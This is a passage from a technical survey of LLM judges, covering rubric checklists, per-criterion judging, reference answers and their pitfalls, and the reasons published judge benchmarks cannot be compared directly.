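RULERS, the method in Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, makes a prompted judge show where in the text it found support for each criterion. It has three stages:

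1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The checklist then stays the same for every text in the task.
2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence that a program can check against the text. If four items concern organisation and get 2, 2, 1 and 0, the result for organisation is 5 out of 8.
3. A regression trained on 200 texts with human scores converts these results into a final score. A further adjustment matches the spread of the human scores.

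Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises errors by the square of their size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The table shows results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The middle column shows ordinary prompted scores after the researchers adjusted them using the same 200 human-scored texts.

| Task | Ordinary score | Ordinary score, adjusted | RULERS |
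|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Adjustment alone accounts for part of the gain on every task. The comparison also somewhat favors RULERS, because its regression can use separate results for each quality, while the adjusted baseline has only one overall score. The regression also learns from people how much each quality should count, which supplies weights when a rubric has none.

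Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement modestly, by 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the task. On summaries, a simpler checklist method did better than RULERS with both Llama judges (0.259 against 0.206 for the smaller model, and 0.461 against 0.445 for the larger).

Hong and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned judges. RULERS leaves the judge's weights unchanged, so it could in principle work with a fine-tuned judge, but the judge would have to return a checklist with evidence. Prometheus 2's failure to reply with a bare integer suggests that a judge trained on one output format may not be able to do this. The checklist would also have any vagueness or gaps in the original rubric.

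### One judgment per criterion

A simpler way to keep criteria apart is to run the judge separately on each one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, this halved the halo effect.

Judging all criteria together can change the verdicts on individual criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging criteria together and separately on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with up to 10 criteria each in this test. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of individual criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs with the same input agreed at least 98% of the time.

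The paper's remedy, SARA, fine-tunes the judge to give the same verdicts when it evaluates all the criteria in one pass as when it evaluates each one separately. During training, the judge evaluates all the criteria together, and a slowly updated copy is given each part of that evaluation with only the relevant criterion. The judge's token probabilities are then moved towards the copy's. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, the share of answers for which all verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, it stayed at 36%.

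A judge can give the same verdicts whether it reads the whole rubric at once or judges each criterion separately, and still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared both methods with human labels, using three prompted judges on nine sets of cases. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracy was within 5 percentage points, and 7 were inconclusive. In the other four, reading the whole rubric at once raised accuracy for two judges on learners' essays, by about 6 points each, and lowered it for one judge on long answers (5.3 points) and another on assistant replies (4.5 points).

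The two methods disagreed on 24.3% of GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts, but its overall accuracy differed by only 1.5 points, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Some of the changes were ordinary variation, since repeating the whole-rubric run on a sample changed 13.8% of verdicts.

Judging each criterion separately took 5,003 requests instead of 1,021 but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because a judge's reasoning about each criterion accounts for much of the cost either way. Separate judgments are therefore affordable when the score for each criterion matters, as in feedback to a student, but they don't reliably make verdicts more accurate.

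Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Decider, a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to return probabilities for all the criteria in one request. It was significantly more accurate than the prompted judges in 8 of 27 comparisons and less accurate in 5, even though those judges assessed one criterion at a time. A fine-tuned judge can evidently assess a whole rubric at once, but the researchers didn't check whether Decider's verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the request.

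### Training on the reason for a preference

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a judge for picking the right answer, regardless of which criterion it used. But people who compare answers often write down why they preferred one. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind RULERS) used these written reasons to fine-tune two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, as comparison judges.

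The same model acts as student and teacher. The student sees the request and both answers, and writes an evaluation. The teacher also sees the human's reason, and assigns its own probabilities to each next token of the student's text. Training reduces the average difference between them:

loss = (1/T) Σₜ KL(studentₜ ‖ teacherₜ)

where T is the number of tokens and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The tokens that name a criterion made up 0.4% of the text in a sample of evaluations but 11.1% of this loss, so the reasons have a large influence on which criteria the judge learns to use.

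The reason can make the teacher more or less certain than the student. In one case, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as the next criterion for a story. The human had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". In another case, the reason made the teacher almost certain of a single word. The researchers suspected that training on such cases makes the judge memorise wording, so they dropped the 70% of tokens where the reason had increased certainty most.

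The table shows the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter judge. The last column is the average over two full tests, RM-Bench and RewardBench2.

| Training | Chat | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics (RewardBench2) | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| Human reasons, all tokens | 76.7% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Human reasons, selected tokens | 80.5% | 79.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

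The reasons helped where it is difficult to choose a criterion and hurt on this mathematics test, where correctness is clearly the deciding criterion. Dropping a random 70% of tokens gave an average of only 79.6%, so it matters which tokens remain. The judge also chose better stories from sets of eight. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred this judge's selections to reference answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those of the judge trained by reinforcement learning.

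Like Auto-J, these judges learned to choose suitable criteria themselves. The tests measured whether they picked the right winner, not whether they followed a criterion supplied by the user. A judge that has learned to put factual accuracy first might therefore pick the more accurate answer even when the user asks it to judge only warmth.

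## What a reference answer does for a judge

With a reference answer, a judge can grade a solution by comparing the two, without first having to solve the task itself. This helps only a little when the question is what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, but a lot when the answer takes a long calculation. If the question is about last week's news, a judge without a reference may have no way to find the answer.

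A reference also shows the judge one way to answer well, with a particular length, tone and choice of content. If a request allows many good answers, the judge may mark an answer down merely for differing from the reference.

### Judges that need a reference and judges that don't

The original Prometheus and InstructScore need a reference in every input. Removing the reference lowered Prometheus's correlations more than removing the rubric did. PandaLM, Auto-J, TIGERScore and Themis work without a reference, while JudgeLM, CritiqueLLM and Praetor work with or without one.

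A developer can write a reference answer for each question on a fixed test once and reuse it for every model. Live conversations keep bringing new requests, each of which would need its own reference, and a developer who already had a good answer could send it to the user without needing the model's.

References can still play a part in training a judge that doesn't take one as input. GPT-4 was given references when it analysed real outputs for TIGERScore's training data, and PandaLM was trained to write its own reference, but only after giving its verdict.

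### JudgeLM with and without references

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4's verdicts on every case with and without the reference answer, so they could train judges on either version. They trained 7-billion-parameter judges on 3,500 cases and tested each one with and without references. They trained one of the judges with "reference drop", which replaces randomly chosen training cases with their no-reference versions.

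| References in training | References in testing | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 75.87% | 73.45% | 19.83% | 6.72% |
| None | Yes | 73.09% | 67.75% | 29.44% | 2.81% |
| All cases | No | 75.69% | 73.40% | 20.89% | 5.71% |
| All cases | Yes | 80.15% | 81.23% | 11.55% | 7.22% |
| Some cases | No | 76.86% | 77.13% | 17.30% | 5.57% |
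| Some cases | Yes | 80.35% | 81.24% | 11.48% | 7.28% |

Giving a judge references in both training and testing raised agreement by 4.28 points and made the judge much less sensitive to the order of the answers. A judge given references only in testing did worse than if it had received none. It was also more sensitive to order, and 29% of its verdicts changed in favour of whichever answer came first.

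Zhu and colleagues describe both mismatches as a "format bias", but one does more harm than the other. The judge trained with references and tested without them lost their benefit. It still agreed with GPT-4 about as often as the judge that had never seen a reference (75.69% against 75.87%), so training with references had not made it noticeably worse at judging without them.

Reference drop produced the highest agreement in each setting. Its lead over the judges trained for that setting is a point or less, which may be chance, since with about 5,000 test cases each agreement figure has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. The practical benefit is that one judge can handle inputs with and without a reference answer, with no visible loss of agreement.

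The gain of 4.28 points is hard to interpret because GPT-4 gave different scores and judgments in most cases depending on whether it had the reference. The labels probably changed with the setting, in which case 75.87% and 80.15% measure agreement with two different sets of verdicts. A judge and a teacher given the same reference are also more likely to agree, whether or not their verdict is right. Zhu and colleagues rechecked the test labels by hand, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

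They also tested the full-size JudgeLM models, which had trained with reference drop, alongside three judges from elsewhere.

| Judge | Agreement without references | Agreement with references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 73.83% | 71.46% |
| PandaLM (7B) | 68.61% | 63.77% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 74.86% | 72.90% |
| JudgeLM (7B) | 81.11% | 84.08% |
| JudgeLM (13B) | 84.33% | 85.47% |
| JudgeLM (33B) | 89.03% | 89.32% |

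PandaLM and Auto-J had never trained with references, so their decline fits the format explanation. GPT-3.5 also declined, although it had not been fine-tuned on a judging format, which suggests that the change of labels accounts for some of the difference. Among the JudgeLM models, the benefit of a reference shrinks with model size, from 2.97 points to 0.29, probably because the largest model already knew more of the answers.

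A reference is also less useful if the judge has to search for it. When Zhu and colleagues hid each reference inside an unrelated paragraph of 50 words, the largest judge's agreement fell from 89.32% to 87.78%, and at 400 words it was 85.59%. The same judge reached 89.03% with no reference, so on these figures it did better without a reference than with one hidden in even the shortest paragraph. Zhu and colleagues present the results as evidence that JudgeLM can find an answer in a longer text.

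Users can also change JudgeLM's preferences without retraining it, by supplying a different reference. For example, a warm, chatty reference for the Eiffel Tower request might move the verdict towards Answer B's style. A reference also lets JudgeLM score a single answer, although it was trained to judge pairs. The user puts the reference in the first position with a score of 10 already filled in, and JudgeLM scores the answer in the second position against it.

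### CritiqueLLM: removing the reference from the critique

A critique written without a reference tends to be vague. GPT-4 may call an answer "mostly accurate" when, with the correct date in front of it, it would have named the error. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CritiqueLLM*, tried to keep that precision in training data for a judge that would often have no reference. They worked in three steps:

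1. GPT-4 answered each request, and people checked its answers and corrected them where necessary. These became the references.
2. GPT-4 scored and criticised answers from ten models, with the reference in view.
3. GPT-4 rewrote each critique to remove direct comparisons with the reference but keep the details. It also checked that the score still fitted the explanation, and changed either if it didn't.

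For Answer B, "The reference gives 1889, but the answer says 1899" might become "The answer says 1899, but the tower was completed in 1889." The second version is a better critique than "mostly accurate", but the judge must supply 1889 from memory. Training on many such sentences could teach a small judge to state corrections it can't verify. For TIGERScore, Jiang and colleagues were more cautious and discarded explanations that relied on the reference.

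Ke and colleagues produced comparison data from the same critiques in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 combined two critiques into a comparison and then removed the reference. In the second, it removed the reference from each critique and then made the comparison. They kept a case only if both methods gave the same result, which eliminated 7.7% of cases.

The revised version of the paper describes a single model trained on scoring and comparison, each with and without references. The training loss is the sum of the average losses for these four types of case, so a type with many examples doesn't outweigh one with few. A short prompt specifies which parts the input contains.

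In their tests of prompted judges on the Chinese test AlignBench, references helped ChatGPT more than GPT-4. For individual answers, a reference raised ChatGPT's Pearson correlation with human scores from 0.292 to 0.443, and GPT-4's from 0.523 to 0.629. When they averaged each of the eight tested models' scores, ChatGPT's correlation rose from 0.778 to 0.955 with references, while GPT-4's was 0.997 without them and 0.995 with them, because its errors on single answers largely cancelled out. References still improved GPT-4's ranking of the eight models slightly, raising its Kendall correlation from 0.929, which means one pair in the wrong order, to 1.

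### How much a better model's answer helps

A language model can write the references instead of a person. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o's answers as references for 11 weaker open models prompted to act as judges. The judges compared pairs of answers from five human-labeled test sets, with each pair shown in both orders. Their average accuracy was 79.1% with RefEval, the researchers' reference method, and 72.3% with a standard prompt without references.

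Only part of this gain of 6.8 points comes from the reference itself.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 72.3% |
| Standard, with a reference added | Judge's own answer | 73.3% |
| Standard, with a reference added | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| The researchers' prompt | None | 73.7% |
| RefMatch: choose the answer closest to the reference | GPT-4o's answer | 77.7% |
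| RefEval | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

Adding GPT-4o's answer to the standard prompt as a reference gained only 1.7 points. RefEval also includes instructions for using the reference. The judge should check facts and numbers against it, consider how it meets the request, and mark an answer down for containing material that the reference doesn't. RefEval gained 5.4 points over the closest baseline, which is the researchers' own prompt without a reference.

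The rule about extra material suits tests that reward brevity. It would penalise Answer B for its travel tip, but it would also penalise an answer that correctly added the name of the tower's engineer.

The next table shows each judge's average accuracy over the five test sets.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Researchers' prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
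| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

The weakest judges gained most from the new prompt and reference answer combined. Mistral 7B improved by 22.6 points over the standard prompt and Llama 3 8B by 17.4, though more than half of each gain came from the new prompt. Compared with using the new prompt alone, adding the reference helped Mistral Nemo most (9.5 points), followed by Mistral 7B (8.4) and Llama 3.1 8B (7.6). It made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B did slightly better without it.

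GPT-4o gained little from references it had written itself. Its accuracy as a judge was 87.6% with RefEval, 86.9% with the standard prompt, and 84.6% when it had to choose the answer closest to its own reference. Better references, edited by people, made every leading model that Shi and colleagues tried more accurate on the part of LLMBar designed to mislead judges.

The team also used RefEval in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 requests, at a cost of about $40. Llama 3 8B learned to imitate these, then wrote five answers to each request and compared them itself to decide which ones to learn from. The finished model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, when it had made those comparisons with the references, and 67.5 when it had made them without. Using a separately trained reward model as the judge worked about as well, with a score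 of 73.9, but the reward model had to be trained on preference labels.

### One correct answer or many

How much a reference helps depends on how closely a correct answer has to resemble it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in 310 news summaries. People had labelled each sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the source article. The judge read the summary alone, or with a human-written reference summary, the article, or both.

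The researchers then ran a similar test on 500 pairs of correct and invented answers to questions with a single right answer, using a passage of background knowledge as the source. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of correct items that it doesn't flag, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| What the judge also saw | Summaries: balanced accuracy | Summaries: correct sentences flagged | Single-answer questions: balanced accuracy |
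|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 80% | 0.645 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 85% | 0.919 |
| Source | 0.769 | 31% | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 70% | 0.903 |

The reference alone did not help the judge evaluate summaries. Suppose an article about a fire gives its cause, the number of people injured and a road closure, but the reference summary covers only the cause and the injuries. If the summary being judged mentions the road closure, the judge reports an error because the reference doesn't mention it, even though it is correct.

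The reference also undid most of the benefit of the article. When the judge had both, it caught more of the faulty sentences than with the article alone (93% against 84%), but it flagged more than twice as many correct ones. Two repeats of the experiment gave almost the same results. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the judge compared the two short summaries because this takes less work than searching the article for evidence.

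On single-answer questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the background knowledge. Some of that advantage is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to approve. A fairer measure is the share of invented answers the judge caught, where the gap was smaller: 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the background knowledge.

The starting point of 0.645 was also unusually low. In another test on the same dataset, hiding the question from the judge raised its balanced accuracy by 0.145. The researchers suggest that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and reject any other, though the two prompts were also worded differently.

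These results come from one judge model, and the test on questions was exploratory. References can still help with summaries. One of the five test sets used by Shi and colleagues contains summaries written to specific instructions, and RefEval raised average accuracy on it from 71.0% to 74.5%. Those judges had to choose the better of two summaries, and the instructions narrowed what a good summary could contain. Kumar's judge had to decide whether each sentence was true to the article, and another summary is poor evidence of what the article does or doesn't say.

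### When the judge trusts its own knowledge instead

A judge may overrule a reference answer it has been given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by changing the reference answers to factual questions. For example, if the altered reference says the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1925, the judge should accept 1925 and reject 1889, because its instructions are to grade against the reference.

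Lee and colleagues tested 13 prompted judges on four sets of questions. They replaced each reference with either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. They paired each altered reference with one answer that matched it and one that didn't. A judge that completely ignored the altered reference would be wrong in both cases and score 0%, while a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

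The table shows the accuracy of six of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. The two columns for original references differ slightly because the two kinds of replacement involved different sets of answers.

| Judge | Original reference (random set) | Random replacement | Original reference (plausible set) | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
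| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

With random replacements for the reference answers, GPT-4o did no better than a judge that rejected every answer. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. GPT-5 mostly followed the reference, and its accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family.

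Several further tests point to the judges' own knowledge as the cause:

- Some judges held a wrong belief about a question. When the altered reference agreed with that belief, accuracy hardly changed.
- Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.
- Judges resisted altered references most on facts that never change and least on facts that change quickly.

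Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the fall on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random replacements, but barely helped with plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points for random replacements and reduced it somewhat for plausible ones. Yet the version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason followed the reference far more closely than the ordinary version. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a model trained to reason may use the extra steps differently from one that is only prompted to.

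Overruling the reference is a fault only when the reference is right. If a typo changes 1889 to 1925 in the answer key, a judge that still grades by 1889 protects the user from the error. But if the question is who leads a country and the judge's knowledge is two years old, overruling the reference makes it fail a correct answer.

### When the judge follows a wrong reference

In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite behaviour in judges that check an AI agent's tool calls. For example, when an agent renting a car passes a vehicle ID to a booking tool, the judge has to decide whether the ID is the right one. The team gave each judge a reference that stated the expected value and where it came from, then replaced only that value with a wrong one.

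They tried this on four judges, two Qwen models and two specialised scoring models (CLM and Jev) that return a probability and no text. On two of the three test sets, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. AUROC fell from 92–100 to 43–78, where guessing gives 50.

The swap also overturned verdicts the judges had got right without a reference. Among correct values a judge had previously accepted, acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points.

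On the third set, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points, and AUROC never fell below 80. Ma and colleagues generated these wrong values with a fixed rule, and the judges could usually recognise them unaided. Even so, acceptance of correct values fell sharply for three of the four judges.

The two studies' results are compatible if a judge follows the reference unless its training strongly favors a different answer. Training data can't show which vehicle ID a search returned a minute ago, but it may contain a fact from a science textbook thousands of times. The differences that Lee and colleagues found between famous and obscure names, and between stable and changing facts, are consistent with this explanation. No experiment has yet tested the same judges on both kinds of question.

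A judge compares every answer to a question with the same reference, so an error in the reference can affect all of those verdicts. Averaging over many answers to the question reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but it won't remove the reference error.

### References that judges write themselves

If there is no reference, the judge can answer the question first and compare the other answer with its own. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 prompted judges, each of which had to decide whether another model's answer was correct.

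The first question was whether a judge is better at grading questions that it can answer itself. On the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.75 on the questions it had answered correctly and 32.74 on the others. This gap alone doesn't show that it grades them better, because questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, and the model being graded has usually answered them correctly too. The judges also approved too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, which causes few errors when most of the answers are right.

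To remove this effect, the researchers used a partial correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answers correctly, J be 1 if its verdict is correct, and A be 1 if the answer under evaluation is correct. Then

r(G, J | A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²) · (1 − r(J, A)²))

Suppose r(G, J) is 0.4, r(G, A) is 0.5 and r(J, A) is 0.6. The partial correlation between G and J, controlling for A, is then 0.1 / 0.69 = 0.14, so most of the apparent link between answering and judging would come from whether the other model's answer was right. The measured partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset.

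When the judges used their own answers as references, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could then choose a judge by how well it answers the questions. But a judge that relies on its own answer will tend to judge correctly when that answer is right and incorrectly when it is wrong. This raises the correlation almost automatically, so the increase doesn't show that the judges became more accurate.

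On MMLU Pro, writing its own reference answers made a judge more accurate than ordinary step-by-step judging did, once the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. A judge below that threshold is likely to reject good answers because they conflict with its own mistakes. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other tests.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, references that the judges wrote themselves raised average accuracy by one point over the standard prompt. GPT-4o's references, used in the same prompt, raised it by 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues found a much larger difference when the writer of the reference had information that the judge lacked. Their judges saw only the last few steps of an agent's work, with long search results cut short. The table shows AUROC. For the last row, a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the references after reading the full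 history.

| Reference | Qwen3-8B, single requests | Qwen3-8B, multi-step tasks | Qwen3.8-27B, single requests | Qwen3.8-27B, multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 66.8 | 92.0 | 78.9 |
| Written by the judge | 81.8 | 68.3 | 92.5 | 81.8 |
| Written from the full history | 89.5 | 83.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

In the last row, the larger judge used references written by the same model, so a difference in size can't explain the gain. The model had reasoning on when it wrote the references and off when it judged. But when it wrote references with reasoning on and only the shortened history to read, the judge scored 85.5 on multi-step tasks, so most of the improvement came from the text that the shortened history left out.

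The judge also reached only 85.5 when given the full history directly. A sentence stating the expected value apparently helped it more than the long record containing that value. With reasoning turned on, the judge reached 90.3 from the full history, still below the 95.1 it reached with a reference and the shortened history.

The writer of these references never saw the value the judge would check. When Ma and colleagues let the writer see it, results improved on the multi-step travel tasks but got worse on the other two test sets. The writer also became up to six times as likely to present a wrong value as the expected one.

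## Why published results for different judges cannot be lined up

Zhu and colleagues report that the largest JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4 in about 90% of cases. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.897 between Prometheus and people, and GemSpanEval scored an F1 of 13.5 for its error spans in the WMT25 task. These figures can't be used to rank the three judges, because each result format needs its own kind of test. Gao and colleagues call the published judges "incomparable" because every team also used its own data and settings.

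### A different measure for each format

Researchers usually check a judge's scores with a correlation. They check comparisons by counting how often the verdict matches the label, and error lists by matching the marked spans or correlating the totals.

In one special case, a correlation and an agreement figure measure the same thing. If there are no ties and the test covers every pair of the scored answers, a judge that puts a share a of the pairs in the right order has a Kendall correlation of

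τ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

so 80% agreement would correspond to 0.6. Published tests rarely meet these conditions. A comparison test pairs answers to the same request, while a correlation often pools answers to many requests, and a judge can raise it just by noticing which requests tend to get good answers. Pearson's r and span F1 have no such formula at all.

Agreement figures also depend on how many verdicts are possible. A judge that guesses is right 50% of the time with two verdicts, about 33% with three, and 25% if it has to pick the best of four answers. To allow for this, one can calculate how far a judge with agreement a has moved from chance c towards a perfect result:

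(a − c) / (1 − c)

Corrected for chance, with every option equally likely, 60% agreement becomes 0.20 for a judge with two possible verdicts, 0.40 with three, and 0.47 for a judge that picks the best of four answers. The baseline is higher when some labels are more common than others. In PandaLM's test set, for example, always choosing the second answer is right 47% of the time.

### Ties and unreadable replies

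Suppose a scoring judge rates both answers in ten pairs. It gives the better answer a higher score in five pairs, a lower score in one, and the same score in four. Its accuracy depends on the rule for ties:

- If ties count as wrong, it is 5/10 = 50%.
- If ties earn half a point, it is 7/10 = 70%.
- If the researchers drop ties, it is 5/6 = 83%.

A comparing judge that always names a winner and gets seven of ten pairs right scores 70% under every rule for counting ties. Depending on the rule, it can therefore beat, equal or lose to the scoring judge, even though neither judge's output changes.

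Studies of Prometheus 2 have used all three rules for scoring ties, and the judge can seem either not to work at all or to work poorly, depending on the rule. In the test by Girrbach and colleagues, it tied on about 60% of pairs, and its accuracy is 21%, 51% or 52% under the different rules.

Kim and colleagues used a fourth rule for the original Prometheus. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs with human preferences, they sampled a score for each answer and repeated this until one answer scored higher. In the earlier example, both answers have 4 as their most probable score, but the probabilities of scores 3, 4 and 5 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the first answer and 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15 for the second. In a single draw, the first answer wins with probability 0.43, the second wins with probability 0.205, and otherwise they tie. If ties are redrawn, the first answer wins 0.43 / 0.635 = 68% of the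 time. Resampling therefore recovers some of the information that a tie hides, but the result depends partly on chance. Prometheus 13B reached 79.2% this way, against 88.7% for GPT-4, and Kim and colleagues warn that the comparison with other ranking models is not exactly fair.

Replies that a program can't read raise the same problem. *RTLC* (2026), a study of prompting methods, counts any output other than "A" or "B" as wrong. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a small judge on the deliberations of a panel of models, reports "parsed accuracy", a name that suggests it leaves out unreadable replies. If a judge gets 70 of 100 pairs right and 20 wrong, and gives unreadable replies for the other 10, its accuracy is 70% when those replies count as wrong and 78% when they are left out.

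### One judge, several results

The results for Prometheus show how much the test set and the labels matter. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Test set | Source of the correct scores | Prometheus (7B) | Prometheus (13B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, rubrics seen in training | Score GPT-4 aimed for when writing the answer | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.742 |
| Its own, unseen rubrics | Score GPT-4 aimed for when writing the answer | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.743 |
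| Vicuna Bench | GPT-4's verdicts | 0.457 | 0.466 | 0.925 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4's verdicts | 0.293 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| FLASK | GPT-4's verdicts | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.835 |
| 45 cases from three of these sets | People | not tested | 0.897 | 0.882 |

The correlation for the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus drops from 0.847 on its own test to 0.457 on Vicuna Bench. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the requests in the training data are long and detailed, while those in Vicuna Bench are short. The labels also differ. On Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK, the labels are GPT-4's own scores, so GPT-4's correlation measures how well it agrees with itself when it judges the same answer again, and no other judge could be expected to match it. On Prometheus's own test, the label is the score an answer was meant to earn. GPT-4 has to guess that score, while Prometheus had trained on 100,000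 examples of the task.

The result with human labels looks like the most independent, but 45 cases are too few to separate 0.897 from 0.882, and the researchers left out coding and mathematics. The cases also can't have been typical of Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. If a judge correlates at 0.47 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 at 0.88 with people, the judge's correlation with people cannot exceed

0.47 × 0.88 + √((1 − 0.47²)(1 − 0.88²)) ≈ 0.83

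Some of the 45 cases came from Prometheus's own test, which probably helped.

A judge's results are even harder to interpret when it is used outside its format. Zhu and colleagues included InstructScore in their table for JudgeLM's test set, although InstructScore was built to list the errors in one text and the test involves deciding which of two answers is better. With reference answers, InstructScore agreed with the labels in 55.80% of cases, the lowest figure in the table, while PandaLM agreed in 63.77%. But InstructScore had the higher F1, at 53.72 against PandaLM's 35.18. The F1 figures seem to give equal weight to "first", "second" and "tie". If so, PandaLM did badly on at least one of the three and made up for it on the more common ones.

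Published results can differ even for the same judge on the same test. PandaLM's developers report 59.26% for the 7-billion-parameter model on their own test set, while *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.97%. This gap of almost ten points is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. One possible reason for it is that the developers ran every pair of responses in both orders and recorded conflicting verdicts as ties, which are rare among the labels.

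### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran the released versions of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on the test sets of all four. They changed the prompts as little as possible, for example so that PandaLM could score a single answer or Prometheus could compare two. They added MT-Bench because none of the four had been trained on multi-turn conversations. The table gives Pearson correlations for the Prometheus test set and accuracy or agreement for the others.

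| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test, unseen rubrics | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.384 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.386 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.591 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus (13B) | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.869 | 53.2% |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – | – |
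| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.563 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 0.741 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.743 | 66.9% |

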